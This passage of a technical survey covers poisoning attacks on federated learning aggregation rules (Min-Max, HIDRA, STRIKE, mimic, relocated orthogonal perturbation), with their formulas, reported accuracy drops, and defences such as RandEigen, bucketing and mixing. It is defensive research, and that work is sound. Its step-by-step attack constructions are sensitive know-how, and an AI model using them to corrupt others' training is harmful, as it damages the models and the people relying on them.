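*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2020) describes an attack in which every malicious client sends −ε times the mean of the honest updates, where ε is positive. The attackers want the server's result to have a negative inner product with the true gradient. The two vectors then point more than 90 degrees apart, so a small training step increases the loss.

Against a plain mean, this attack works like scaled sign flipping. With 21 honest and 14 malicious clients, the mean is (0.6 − 0.4ε)g, which reverses only when ε exceeds 1.5. At ε = 0.1, the mean still points in the direction of g and has 0.56 of its length. A rule that selects one of the malicious copies does much worse, because it returns −0.1g and moves the model backwards by a tenth of the normal step.

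Krum returns a copy when the honest noise is large enough. The copies lie (1 + ε)‖g‖ from the honest mean, and with 14 copies among 35 updates, Krum can return one if that distance is at most about 2.3R. The last column of the table gives the smallest R, relative to the length of g, at which this happens. The calculation assumes independent noise in many dimensions.

| ε | Plain mean | Noise at which Krum returns −εg |
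|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56g | 0.48‖g‖ |
| 0.5 | 0.4g | 0.65‖g‖ |
| 1 (sign flipping) | 0.2g | 0.87‖g‖ |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.08‖g‖ |
| 4 (calibrated omniscient attack) | −g | 2.17‖g‖ |

With enough noise, even −4g can lie among the honest updates. Early in training, while the gradient is still large, a small ε is the safer choice for attackers who want Krum to return one of their copies.

The coordinate-wise median has a similar weakness. When the same 14 attackers send −ε times the honest mean, the median typically returns their value in every coordinate where (1 + ε) times the size of the honest mean is less than about one standard deviation. At ε = 0.1, this reverses the update in every coordinate where the size of the honest mean is less than about 0.88 standard deviations. In noisier coordinates, the attackers can use a larger ε and push the model backwards faster.

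### Min-Max and Min-Sum

Instead of fixing ε or z in advance, attackers can calculate the largest shift that the spread of the honest updates will cover. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, proposed two ways of doing this. Let $x_i$ be the honest updates, $\bar{x}$ their mean and p a harmful direction. Every attacker sends

$$m = \bar{x} + c\,p$$

with the largest c that satisfies a chosen distance limit. The Min-Max attack requires that m be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

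$$\max_i \|m - x_i\| \le \max_{i,j} \|x_i - x_j\|.$$

The Min-Sum attack instead limits the sum of squared distances, which may not exceed the largest such sum for any honest update:

$$\sum_i \|m - x_i\|^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \|x_i - x_j\|^2.$$

Suppose the honest values are 1, 2, 3 and 10 and the attackers want to push the result down. The largest distance between two honest values is 9, so the lowest value Min-Max can send is 1, which is 9 away from 10. Min-Sum can send −2. Its squared distances to the honest values are 9, 16, 25 and 144, which add up to 194, the same total as for the honest 10.

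The Min-Sum condition has a simpler equivalent. Both sides contain the total squared distance of the honest updates from their mean, and once that cancels, only this remains:

$$\|m - \bar{x}\| \le \max_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|.$$

The attackers can move their updates as far from the mean as the most distant honest update, so one honest client with unusual data can let every attacker move farther. In the million-parameter example, where honest clients lie at nearly equal distances, both attacks allow a shift of about R.

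Two choices of the direction p give versions of the earlier attacks. If p is minus the vector of standard deviations, the attackers shift every coordinate by the same number of standard deviations, z, as in A Little Is Enough, but they set z by distance instead of by counting clients. If p is minus the honest mean g divided by its length, the result is inner-product manipulation with ε = c/‖g‖ − 1, where c is the permitted shift. For example, if ‖g‖ is 200 and c is 1,000, ε is 4.

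These attacks usually rely on collusion. One attacker computes the malicious update and the others send copies or slight variations of it. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, doubt that this is practical in large systems. Attackers usually need to control about 20% of clients, so in a system with a million phones they would have to synchronise 200,000 devices that join and leave unpredictably.

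In their alternative, each infected device computes its own honest update and adds a predefined harmful vector. The device sets the size of that vector using only the global models it has received from the server. The devices never communicate, but they share a goal because they run the same malware. In tests on six datasets, the attack got past eight defences and did more damage than six existing attacks. A server that holds its own trusted data can limit the attack, though in many federated systems the server holds no client data by design.

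### How small biases add up

A bias too small to matter in one round can move a model far if it has the same direction in every round. Suppose the loss for one parameter θ is 0.005(θ − θ*)², where θ* is the best value, so the gradient is 0.01(θ − θ*). The learning rate is 0.1, and the attackers add 0.01 to the aggregated gradient in every round. Starting at θ*, the parameter moves 0.001 in the first round. It is about 0.1 from θ* after 100 rounds and 0.63 after 1,000, and it eventually settles 1.0 away, where the true gradient cancels the bias.

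If the attackers choose the sign of the bias at random each round, most of the pushes cancel and the parameter typically stays within about 0.02 of θ*. Many rules have several equally damaging positions, such as one on each side of the median in every coordinate, and an attacker who alternates between them loses most of the effect. Schroth and colleagues therefore have the attacker look each round for the update that shifts the aggregate most, considering only shifts in almost the same direction as the previous one.

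The curvature of the loss limits the total drift. If the loss were 100 times more sharply curved, the same bias would move the parameter by only 0.01. Hidden attacks therefore do the most damage in flat directions, where the honest gradient corrects the drift only weakly.

Momentum also limits the drift. If the batch noise is independent from round to round, β = 0.9 cuts its standard deviation to about 23%, and β = 0.99 cuts it to about 7%. Attackers who stay within a fixed number of standard deviations must then make much smaller changes. However, momentum does not average these changes away, because they point in the same direction every round.

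Compression can add noise back. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2026) studies clients that save bandwidth by sending only some randomly chosen coordinates, which the server scales up. If each client sends 1% of its coordinates, the variance from this step can reach 99 times the squared length of the gradient. Even clients with identical gradients can then send different updates. In the paper's method, the server chooses the same coordinates for every client in each round, so clients with identical gradients still send identical values. The method also applies momentum after compression, which smooths out the remaining noise.

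### HIDRA and the reply to it

An attacker who shifts the median by one standard deviation in each of d coordinates causes a total error of √d standard deviations. Statisticians have developed aggregation rules whose error bound does not grow with the number of model parameters. Their error is at most of the order of σ√q, where σ² is the largest variance of the honest updates in any direction and q is the share of malicious clients.

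They achieve this by checking the variance in every direction, not only along the coordinate axes. The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most. If the variance in that direction exceeds a threshold, the server removes the updates farthest along it, or gives them less weight, and repeats. Attackers who all push the same way can be detected because a group with share q at distance r from the honest mean shifts the overall mean by qr but also adds about q(1 − q)r² to the variance.

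*Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) introduced HIDRA, an attack that keeps the variance of the updates just below the threshold that triggers the server's filter. All malicious clients send the same vector, shifted from the honest mean in the direction that shrinks the aggregate towards zero. The server must set its threshold above the honest variance to avoid discarding honest clients, and earlier implementations set it at about 4.5 times that variance. With that threshold and 20% of clients malicious, the attackers can place their vector about 4.5σ from the honest mean, where σ is the standard deviation of the honest updates, and shift the average by about 0.9σ without triggering the filter.

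That error alone would be modest, but a shortcut in the implementations makes HIDRA destructive. Finding the direction of greatest variance took about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters, and the time grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Implementations therefore split each update into chunks of 1,000 coordinates and filter each chunk separately, which lets the attackers shift every chunk by 0.9σ. A network with 320,000 parameters has 320 chunks, so the total error is √320 times larger, or about 16σ.

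Choudhary and colleagues tested HIDRA with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, that all drew on the same data. Against a defence called Filtering, HIDRA reduced accuracy on MNIST from 94% to 7%. Accuracy fell by 70 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and by 62 on CIFAR-10. Earlier attacks, including inner-product manipulation, reduced accuracy by less than 5 points in the same setting. When the attackers knew only their own honest updates, HIDRA still reduced accuracy by 86 points on MNIST but by only 26 on CIFAR-10. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that a defence designed for HIDRA could detect its signature.

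They also argued that the bottleneck is fundamental. They proved that, for a particular family of inputs, any fast rule with a dimension-independent guarantee would also give a fast way to approximate the direction of greatest variance, and they knew of no way to do this fast enough for large models.

Two of the same researchers helped develop RandEigen in response (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*). Its running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the input. It first compresses each full update into roughly a thousand random combinations of its coordinates, which approximately preserves distances, and then looks for the direction of greatest variance in this smaller space. This removes the need for chunks. RandEigen stops filtering when the largest variance stops changing between rounds of removal or the number of removals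 reaches a limit, so it needs no preset variance threshold.

With 20% of clients malicious, RandEigen kept 93.4% accuracy on MNIST under HIDRA, compared with 9.8% for Filtering. On a sentiment-analysis task with the language model BERT, it kept 92.7%, compared with 43.7%. Aggregation took about two seconds per round instead of 37. Without an attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy by at most two points.

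The experiments support RandEigen better than its proof does. The theorem covers malicious shares of up to one twelfth, and at that share it bounds the expected error at about 116σ. At the same share, HIDRA's formula gives an error of only about 10σ against the chunked filter on a 320,000-parameter network. The theorem alone therefore does not rule out damage as large as HIDRA caused. The bound also becomes looser as the number of attackers falls, which suggests the proof can be tightened.

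HIDRA's failure against RandEigen is also limited evidence, because HIDRA exploits thresholds and chunks, and RandEigen has neither. The federated tests did not include A Little Is Enough, inner-product manipulation or Min-Max. Lee and colleagues state that attacks might succeed with little bias in each step, and that their defence does not cover such attacks.

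## How differences between honest clients give attackers cover

A hidden attacker's updates can deviate only as far as the spread of the honest updates allows. In most of the examples so far, that spread came from batch noise, which clients can reduce with larger batches or momentum. But honest clients with different data send different updates even without noise. A hospital that treats mostly children and one that treats mostly pensioners will compute different gradients for the same model, however many patients each has.

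Differences between honest clients widen the range of updates that look normal, which makes malicious updates easier to hide. They also make honest clients with rare data look like outliers, so a filter may remove those clients instead of the attackers.

### Wider spread and rare data

Suppose batch noise alone would put each honest update about 3 units from the honest mean, and differences in data alone would put it about 4 units away. If the two effects are independent, each update lies about √(3² + 4²) = 5 units from the mean. Min-Max and Min-Sum can shift a malicious update by roughly that distance, so the differences in data raise the largest possible shift from about 3 units to about 5.

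Differences between honest clients also help outward attackers, because these attackers can move a median by about one standard deviation of the honest values. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* reports tests on MNIST with 20 clients, six of them Byzantine. In each test, part of the training data was sorted by digit, so that each client received only a few digits from that part, and the rest was distributed at random. Under the most damaging of six attacks, the coordinate-wise median reached 86.8% accuracy when 50% of the data was sorted, 52.8% at 60%, and 9.2% at 70%, which is no better than guessing. The most damaging attack in all three cases was a long vector pointing opposite to the honest mean.

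Robust rules can fail to learn from rare data even when every client is honest. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) gave each digit in MNIST about half as many images as the one before and divided the images among honest clients by digit. In both the training and test sets, the two most common digits made up 75% of the images and the three most common made up 88%. The plain mean reached 99% accuracy, but the median reached 80%, the geometric median 83% and Krum 90%, so the models trained with these three rules had learned little beyond the common digits. Larger batches would not have helped, because they reduce the noise in each client's update but not the differences between clients.

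Krum does worst when the honest updates form several separate groups, because it returns one client's update and no one client represents all the groups. In *SpectralKrum*'s tests, which divided CIFAR-10 very unevenly among clients, Krum's average accuracy across attacks was only 26–28%, below that of the coordinate-wise median.

### The mimic attack

Attackers can exploit this weakness without inventing an update. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, every Byzantine client copies the update of one honest client. The copied client's data then count several times, which reduces the influence of other clients' data.

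For example, suppose five honest clients send +1 and five send −1, so the honest mean is 0. Two attackers copy a client that sends +1. The server now has seven values of +1 and five of −1, so the median is +1. Krum also returns +1, because those updates have more identical neighbours. Both results ignore the five honest clients that sent −1, whereas the plain mean would move only to 0.17.

During roughly the first pass through the data, the attackers estimate the direction in which the honest updates vary most. In each later round, they copy the honest update that lies farthest along that direction. This keeps the bias consistent from round to round, which hidden attacks require. A server could look for exact duplicates, but the attackers could defeat that check by adding a little noise to each copy.

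Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with 25 clients, five of them Byzantine. In the heterogeneous version, each honest client held images of roughly one digit. The last column shows the effect of bucketing, a defence explained below.

| Rule | Accuracy, same data | Accuracy, heterogeneous data | Heterogeneous data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
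| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

When all clients draw on the same data, the attackers' choice of which client to copy hardly matters, so the attack has little effect. Centred clipping also works well on heterogeneous data. It shortens the updates of unusual clients but still includes all of them.

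### STRIKE and skewed updates

Mimic over-weights one client, but a more damaging attack exploits how the updates of the whole honest group are distributed. In *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted the updates of 100 honest clients training on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data. Many of the updates formed a dense cluster some distance from the honest mean, a pattern they call gradient skew. The plots are only suggestive, because they use a non-linear method to reduce very long vectors to two dimensions. But the pattern is easy to produce. In the running example, the honest values are 1, 2, 3 and 10, so three of them lie close together while the mean of all four is 4.

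Most robust rules favour dense groups of updates. Liu and colleagues' attack, STRIKE, therefore hides in the dense cluster and pulls away from the honest mean. The attackers know all the honest updates but not the server's rule. They proceed in two stages:

1. They compute the mean and the coordinate-wise median of the honest updates. With skewed data, the median usually lies on the same side of the mean as the dense cluster. The attackers rank the honest updates by how far they lie in the direction from mean to median, and take the top n − 2f as the cluster S.
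2. Every attacker sends the same vector,

$$m = \bar{x}_S + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar{x}_S - \bar{x}) \odot \sigma_S,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ and $\sigma_S$ are the cluster's mean and standard deviation in each coordinate, $\bar{x}$ is the honest mean, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. They choose the largest α that leaves m no farther from any member of S than the two most distant members are from each other.

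The cluster of n − 2f honest updates and the f malicious updates together make n − f, the number of updates the server expects to be honest. The f honest clients outside the cluster then look like the attackers.

In the running example, f is 1 and the honest median of 2.5 is below the honest mean of 4, so the attacker searches downwards from the mean. The cluster of 1, 2 and 3 has a diameter of 2, and the lowest value the attacker can send is 1. The server receives 1, 1, 2, 3 and 10. Krum returns 1, and the median and trimmed mean return 2. Each result is 1 farther from the honest mean than when the attacker sent 84.

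Liu and colleagues tested STRIKE with 20% of clients Byzantine on CIFAR-10; ImageNet-12, a subset of the ImageNet photo collection; and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each of 3,597 writers is a separate client. They compared it with six other attacks: sign flipping, A Little Is Enough, inner-product manipulation, Min-Max, Min-Sum and mimic. STRIKE produced the lowest accuracy against each of seven defences on every dataset. The table gives accuracy under STRIKE for three of the defences, with accuracy under the strongest other attack in brackets.

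| Dataset | DnC | MultiKrum | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.2% (60.8%) | 42.9% (47.6%) | 48.3% (49.2%) |
| ImageNet-12 | 53.4% (59.8%) | 27.2% (52.7%) | 43.0% (51.4%) |
| FEMNIST | 17.6% (75.4%) | 22.1% (62.1%) | 55.2% (58.4%) |

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed the defence DnC (divide-and-conquer) alongside the Min-Max attack. DnC uses a random sample of coordinates to find the direction in which the updates vary most, then discards the updates that lie farthest along it. It resisted the six older attacks better than almost any other defence, but on FEMNIST its accuracy under STRIKE was 57.84 percentage points lower than under Min-Max, the next strongest attack. A likely reason is that when honest updates are skewed, the updates farthest along that direction belong to honest clients with rare data.

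The small margins on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence that STRIKE is the stronger attack, because Liu and colleagues tried eight strengths of STRIKE and reported the most damaging one in each case, but ran A Little Is Enough and inner-product manipulation at fixed strengths. Tuning is unlikely to explain a gap of 58 points, however. STRIKE's lead also shrank as the clients' data became more alike, as expected if the attack depends on skew.

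### Momentum, bucketing and mixing

Momentum averages out batch noise but not the differences between clients' data. In the example with noise of 3 and heterogeneity of 4, β = 0.9 cuts the noise to about 0.7, but the total spread falls only from 5 to 4.1. Karimireddy and colleagues found that momentum alone did not stop the A Little Is Enough or inner-product manipulation attacks on heterogeneous data.

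They proposed bucketing to reduce the differences themselves. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into small groups, averages each group and applies its usual rule to the averages. A group of clients with different data is more typical of the whole population than any one of them. If the server randomly pairs the seven values of +1 and five of −1 in the mimic example, the median of the six averages is 0 in 85% of shuffles and 0.5 in the rest. Without bucketing, the median is 1.

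With groups of size s, the average squared distance between honest inputs falls by a factor of s. But one attacker can contaminate a whole group, so the malicious share can grow by the same factor. Five attackers among 20 clients can contaminate five of ten pairs, and no rule can handle inputs that are half malicious. In the tests in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, every rule with bucketing failed with more than four attackers among 20 clients.

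Nearest-neighbour mixing doesn't use random groups. It replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, itself included. If the honest values are 1, 2, 3 and 10, the malicious value is 84, and f = 1, each honest value becomes 4 and the malicious one becomes 24.75. The median of the mixed values is 4, which equals the honest mean.

Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing turns a rule with coefficient κ into one whose coefficient is at most

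$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1).$$

This improves on κ only when f/n is small, and never when it is above one ninth. In practice, mixing helps at much larger values of f/n. Allouah and colleagues tested mixing on very unevenly divided MNIST data with four attackers among 17 clients, a share of 24%. The table shows each method's accuracy under the worst of five attacks. Without attackers, ordinary averaging reached 98%.

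| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Bucketing made the geometric median worse here, while mixing improved every rule. Mixing computes the distance between every pair of updates, so its computation grows with the square of the number of clients, as Krum's does.

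Under STRIKE, mixing helps the attackers. In the running example, the server receives 1, 1, 2, 3 and 10. The four lowest values are one another's nearest neighbours, so mixing replaces each of them with their average, 1.75, and the median falls from 2 to 1.75. Liu and colleagues report the same pattern on ImageNet-12, where adding mixing to DnC lowered accuracy under STRIKE from 53.4% to 38.9%. Adding it to the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median lowered accuracy by about three points in each case.

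When honest clients' data differ extremely, mixing fails even against simpler attacks, because an honest client's nearest neighbours start to include attackers. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* reports an experiment with 20 clients, six of them attackers that sent long vectors. Mixing helped most rules when up to 60% of the data was sorted by digit, but the same rules failed above 80%.

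### How attackers exploit centred clipping

Centred clipping did best against mimic, and Karimireddy and colleagues recommended it for practical use. It measures every update from a reference point, usually the previous round's aggregate. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) showed that attackers can use this reference point too. Every client receives the global model in each round, so an attacker who knows the learning rate can recover the previous aggregate by dividing the latest change in the model by that rate.

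Suppose the reference point is (0, 0), the honest mean is (3, 0) and the clipping radius is 1. If an attacker adds a sideways push of 1 to the honest mean, it sends (3, 1). Clipping shortens this to about (0.95, 0.32), which removes two thirds of the push and leaves a useful step in the honest direction. If the attacker instead adds the push to the reference point, it sends (0, 1), which is within the radius, so clipping doesn't reduce the push at all.

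Clipping limits only the length of an update's difference from the reference point, so attackers can choose its direction. In what Özfatura and colleagues call relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP), the attackers start with a vector of ones and remove the part parallel to a target, which is mostly the previous aggregate. They scale the remainder to a fixed length and add it to the previous aggregate. Strong momentum, which protects the server against noise, also makes the aggregate turn slowly, so the attackers' push points in nearly the same direction every round and its effect accumulates. The push also shifts the next reference point.

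Checking the angle between each update and the reference point would not necessarily expose the attackers. In one test with β = 0.9, the malicious updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 to the reference point (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.2 for the honest updates.

Özfatura and colleagues tested ROP with five attackers among 25 clients. Against centred clipping with β = 0.99, the attack reduced accuracy by nearly 35% on CIFAR-10 and by 40% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The clients all had similar data, so the attack does not depend on heterogeneity, because the clipping radius gives it enough room. A smaller radius leaves less room, but on heterogeneous data the smallest one tested, combined with β = 0.99, prevented the model from learning even without attackers. A Little Is Enough also became about as strong as ROP on heterogeneous data, because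 its push grows with the spread among honest clients while ROP's stays fixed.

Özfatura and colleagues proposed a defence that makes the reference point hard to predict. The server sorts clients by the angle between their updates and the reference point, then forms random groups that mix clients from different parts of the ranking. It clips the groups' averages one after another, using each result as the reference point for the next group. With β = 0.9, the defence brought accuracy under ROP close to its level without an attack. It works less well when several attackers land in the same group, which A Little Is Enough makes more likely.

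In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the server instead computes the reference direction from a small vetted dataset. It then turns each client's update towards that direction, with a larger correction for updates that diverge more. Attackers cannot poison this reference, but the correction also weakens the contributions of honest clients with unusual data.

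Attackers can exploit another weakness of centred clipping without knowing the reference point. An update farther than the clipping radius τ from the current estimate still has a pull of length τ, however distant it is. The truncated-quadratic rule in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* ignores such updates. Suppose the estimate is already at the honest mean of 4, τ is 7, and the server receives 1, 2, 3 and 10 from honest clients and 84 from an attacker. Clipping moves the estimate to 5.4, while the truncated-quadratic rule leaves it at 4. If the attacker sends 11 instead, its update is just within the radius, and both rules move the estimate to 5.4.

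The experiments match this example. With seven attackers among 20 clients and half of the MNIST data sorted by digit, the new rule's lowest accuracy across six attacks was 91.5%, compared with 65.0% for Krum and 57.8% for the coordinate-wise median. It did worst under A Little Is Enough, a hidden attack, where a rule closely related to centred clipping reached 94.3%. The new rule's advantage is against outward attacks. Its radius has to grow with the honest spread to avoid discarding honest clients, so heterogeneity still lets hidden attackers deviate further.

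Measuring distances in fewer dimensions also leaves attackers with cover. *SpectralKrum* uses past aggregates to estimate the directions in which training normally moves, then runs Krum using only those directions. It had no consistent advantage over simpler rules against Min-Max or against attackers who train on wrong labels, because the malicious updates lie in the same directions as honest ones.

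### The error that no method removes

Suppose that of ten clients, eight send 0 and two send 8, and that up to two are Byzantine. If the clients that send 8 are Byzantine, the honest mean is 0. If they are honest and two of the others are Byzantine, the honest clients send six 0s and two 8s, so their mean is 2. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any estimate it makes of the honest mean is off by at least 1 in at least one of them.

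Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version of this limit for training. For any algorithm and any number of rounds, there are clients for which the squared length of the gradient at the final model is at least of the order of (f/n)G², where G is the heterogeneity measure defined earlier. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* cites a version with the constant ¼. With 20% of clients Byzantine, the remaining gradient can still be about 0.22G long whatever the server does. Allouah and colleagues showed that mixing combined with a standard rule reaches the same order, so a better rule can improve only the constant.

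The limit disappears if one model can fit every honest client's data. Every honest gradient is zero at that model, so attackers lose their cover as training approaches it. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach such a model if the spread between clients shrinks with the gradient, and fast enough for the share of attackers. They also found that larger networks had less spread relative to the gradient. But no network, however large, can fit clients who give different labels to the same input.

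## Why no rule beats the average against both attacks

When ten clients send eight 0s and two 8s, the server cannot tell which of two possible honest means is correct. Yi and colleagues used the same kind of ambiguity to argue that defences against outward attacks and defences against hidden attacks must interfere with each other.

### Eleven updates with two explanations

Yi and colleagues compare two attacks in a thought experiment. In the outward attack described earlier, four malicious updates surround seven honest ones, and f = 5. In the hidden attack, the four malicious updates lie inside the convex hull of the honest ones. Without the labels "honest" and "malicious", the two pictures look the same, so a rule that doesn't know the range or variance of honest updates has to return the same answer in both cases, although the right answers differ.

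One dimension is enough to show the problem. The following numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from Yi and colleagues' paper:

$$-7,\ -5,\ -1,\ 0,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 3.5,\ 4.5$$

They add up to 0, so their average is 0. Here are two ways in which they could have come about:

| Case | Malicious updates | Honest updates | Honest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attack | four of the 1s | −7, −5, −1, 0, 1, 3.5, 4.5 | −4/7 |
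| Outward attack | −7, −5, 3.5, 4.5 | −1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4/7 |

The average is off by 4/7, or about 0.57, in both cases. A higher output can reduce the error in the outward case but increases it in the hidden case, and a lower output does the reverse. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return 1. They are off by 0.43 in the outward case, slightly less than the average, and by 1.57 in the hidden case, nearly three times as much. The two filters that Yi and colleagues combine in their scheme return 5/6 and −5/6, one on each side of the average.

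Yi and colleagues describe each round as a zero-sum game between the attackers and the rule. Choosing at random does not help the server here, though it helps players in many such games. Whatever number the server draws, its distances to −4/7 and 4/7 add up to at least 8/7, so the expected errors in the two cases also add up to at least 8/7, which is the total for the average.

### When the two cases conflict

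Yi and colleagues write in their abstract that no single rule is guaranteed to improve on the plain average under both types of attack. Their thought experiment supports a stronger version of the claim, that any rule which does better than the average in one case does worse in the other. The stronger version depends on where the two honest means lie.

Let a be the average of all the updates, p and q the honest means in the two cases, and y the output of some other rule. If a lies on the straight line segment between p and q, then

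$$\|a-p\| + \|a-q\| = \|p-q\| \le \|y-p\| + \|y-q\|.$$

The equality holds because a is on the segment, and the inequality is the triangle inequality. So y's two errors add up to at least as much as a's. If y is closer to p than a is, it must be farther from q.

If a is not on the segment, the stronger claim fails. Let y be the point of the segment nearest to a. Seen from y, the directions to a and to p are at least 90 degrees apart, which gives

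$$\|a-p\|^2 \ge \|a-y\|^2 + \|y-p\|^2 > \|y-p\|^2.$$

The same holds for q, so y beats the average in both cases. The stronger claim therefore holds exactly when the average lies between the two honest means.

Replacing 3.5 and 4.5 with 7.5 and 8.5 in the 11 numbers removes the conflict. The average becomes 8/11, or 0.73, but the honest mean is 4/7 whether the four 1s or the four outermost values are malicious, so a rule that returned 4/7 would be exactly right in both cases. Yi and colleagues' two pictures both have their honest mean at (0, 0), so for the same reason they support the stronger claim only if one is a shifted copy of the other. If the points coincided without a shift, a rule that returned (0, 0) would be right both times.

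In more than one dimension there is a middle ground. Suppose p and q both lie at distance r from the average, in directions that differ by an angle θ. The midpoint between them is off by

$$r\,\sin(\theta/2)$$

in both cases. No output can guarantee less, because the distance between p and q is twice this amount and any output is at least half that distance from one of them. With the average at (0, 0) and honest means at (4, 3) and (4, −3), for example, r is 5, and the point (4, 0) is off by only 3 in both cases. At 90 degrees the best common error is 0.71r. Only at 180 degrees does it equal r, so that the average is the best compromise.

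An exact conflict, where θ is 180 degrees, would almost never arise by chance. The honest mean always lies on the opposite side of the average from the mean of the malicious updates, so θ is also the angle between the two suspect groups, seen from the average. In a million dimensions, two unrelated groups would be about 90 degrees apart.

But an attacker who knows the honest updates can create one. The attacker picks as many honest clients as there are Byzantine clients and computes the mean of their updates. The attacker then reflects that mean through the mean of the remaining honest updates and has every Byzantine client send the result. In the hidden case above, the honest updates −7, −5, 3.5 and 4.5 have a mean of −1, and the other three, −1, 0 and 1, have a mean of 0. Reflecting −1 through 0 gives 1, so every Byzantine client sends 1. This works in any number of dimensions as long as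 fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine.

### No input is an exception to the weaker claim

The version in the abstract needs no condition on the angle. Suppose the server knows that exactly b clients are Byzantine, and lists every group of n − b clients that could be the honest one. For the 11 numbers and b = 4, the list has 330 groups. Call the mean of a group $c_S$ and the number of groups N. Every client belongs to equally many groups, so the average of all the $c_S$ is simply a. For any output y, it follows that

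$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_S \|y - c_S\|^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_S \|a - c_S\|^2 + \|y-a\|^2.$$

The last term is positive unless y equals a. Any output other than the average therefore has a larger mean squared error over the list, so it does worse than the average for at least one group. This holds for every input, including one with seven updates near 0 and four at a million.

The equation also shows that the plain average is the best estimate, in mean squared error, if every group of b clients is equally likely to be the malicious one regardless of what its members sent. Hardly anyone would believe this when four updates are at a million. Robust rules rest instead on the assumption that a distant update is more likely to be malicious. They outperform the average to the extent that this assumption is true, and a hidden attack makes it false.

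### Two lower bounds from one example

The same ambiguity limits the coefficients λ and κ, which bound a rule's error relative to the diameter and the variance of the honest group. Suppose n − f clients send 0 and f clients send 1. With n = 10 and f = 3, the server receives seven 0s and three 1s.

In the outward case, the three 1s are malicious and all honest updates are 0. The diameter and variance of the honest updates are therefore both zero, so a rule that satisfies either definition with a finite λ or κ must return exactly 0.

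In the hidden case, three of the seven 0s are malicious, and the honest mean is 3/7. The server receives the same ten numbers as before, so the rule again returns 0 and is off by 3/7.

For general n and f, the honest mean in the hidden case is f/(n − f), the diameter is 1 and the variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the error by the diameter gives the bound that Farhadkhani and colleagues state for λ. Dividing the squared error by the variance gives the one that Allouah and colleagues proved for κ:

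$$\lambda \ge \frac{f}{n-f}, \qquad \kappa \ge \frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

With n = 10 and f = 3, no rule can have a λ below 0.43 or a κ below 0.75.

The plain average of the ten numbers is 0.3. In the outward case it is off by 0.3 where the definitions permit no error, which is why the average has no finite coefficient. In the hidden case it is off by only 0.13, compared with 0.43 for every rule with a finite coefficient, because being robust in either sense forces a rule to return 0 on this input. In general, the average's error in the hidden case is f/n times that of any robust rule.

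Bareilles and colleagues regard this behaviour as a minimum requirement because n − f updates that agree form a majority, and any reasonable rule should return their common value. This is hard to dispute when the server has no other information. But in the hidden case, three of the seven clients in that majority are malicious, and the four honest ones would not have been a majority on their own.

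The example does not depend on the honest updates being identical. If the seven 0s were scattered with a standard deviation of 0.01, a rule with κ = 1 would have to return a value within 0.01 of their mean, and its error in the hidden case would hardly change.

Two outward attacks can also conflict. Suppose that of ten clients, three send −1, four send 0 and three send a value just below 1, and again f is 3. Either outer group could be malicious, so the honest mean is either −3/7 or just below 3/7, and the average of all ten updates is about halfway between. MultiKrum, set to keep the seven lowest-scoring updates, drops the −1s because they lie slightly farther out, and returns about 3/7. If the clients that sent −1 are honest, MultiKrum is off by about 6/7, twice as much as the average. Bareilles and colleagues used this example to prove that MultiKrum's κ is at least 4f/(n − 2f), four times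 the general lower bound, when it keeps n − f updates and n is greater than 3f. The trimmed mean drops both outer groups and returns 0, which is almost exactly the average.

### How a rule can lose to the average and still be optimal

Several papers call their rules optimal or near-optimal, but such rules can still lose to a plain average on many inputs. An optimal rule has the lowest possible value of a coefficient such as κ, which describes only the worst ratio of error to spread over all inputs.

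The running example of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 84 with f = 1 shows how the ratio differs between the two cases. If 84 is malicious, the honest mean is 4 and the honest variance is 12.5. If 1 is malicious and 84 is honest, the honest mean is 24.75 and the honest variance is about 1,180. The table gives each output's error, with the ratio of squared error to variance in brackets.

| Output | 84 is malicious | 1 is malicious |
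|---|---|---|
| Average, 20 | 16 (20.5) | 4.75 (0.02) |
| Median, 3 | 1 (0.08) | 21.75 (0.40) |
| Midpoint of the two honest means, 14.375 | 10.375 (8.6) | 10.375 (0.09) |

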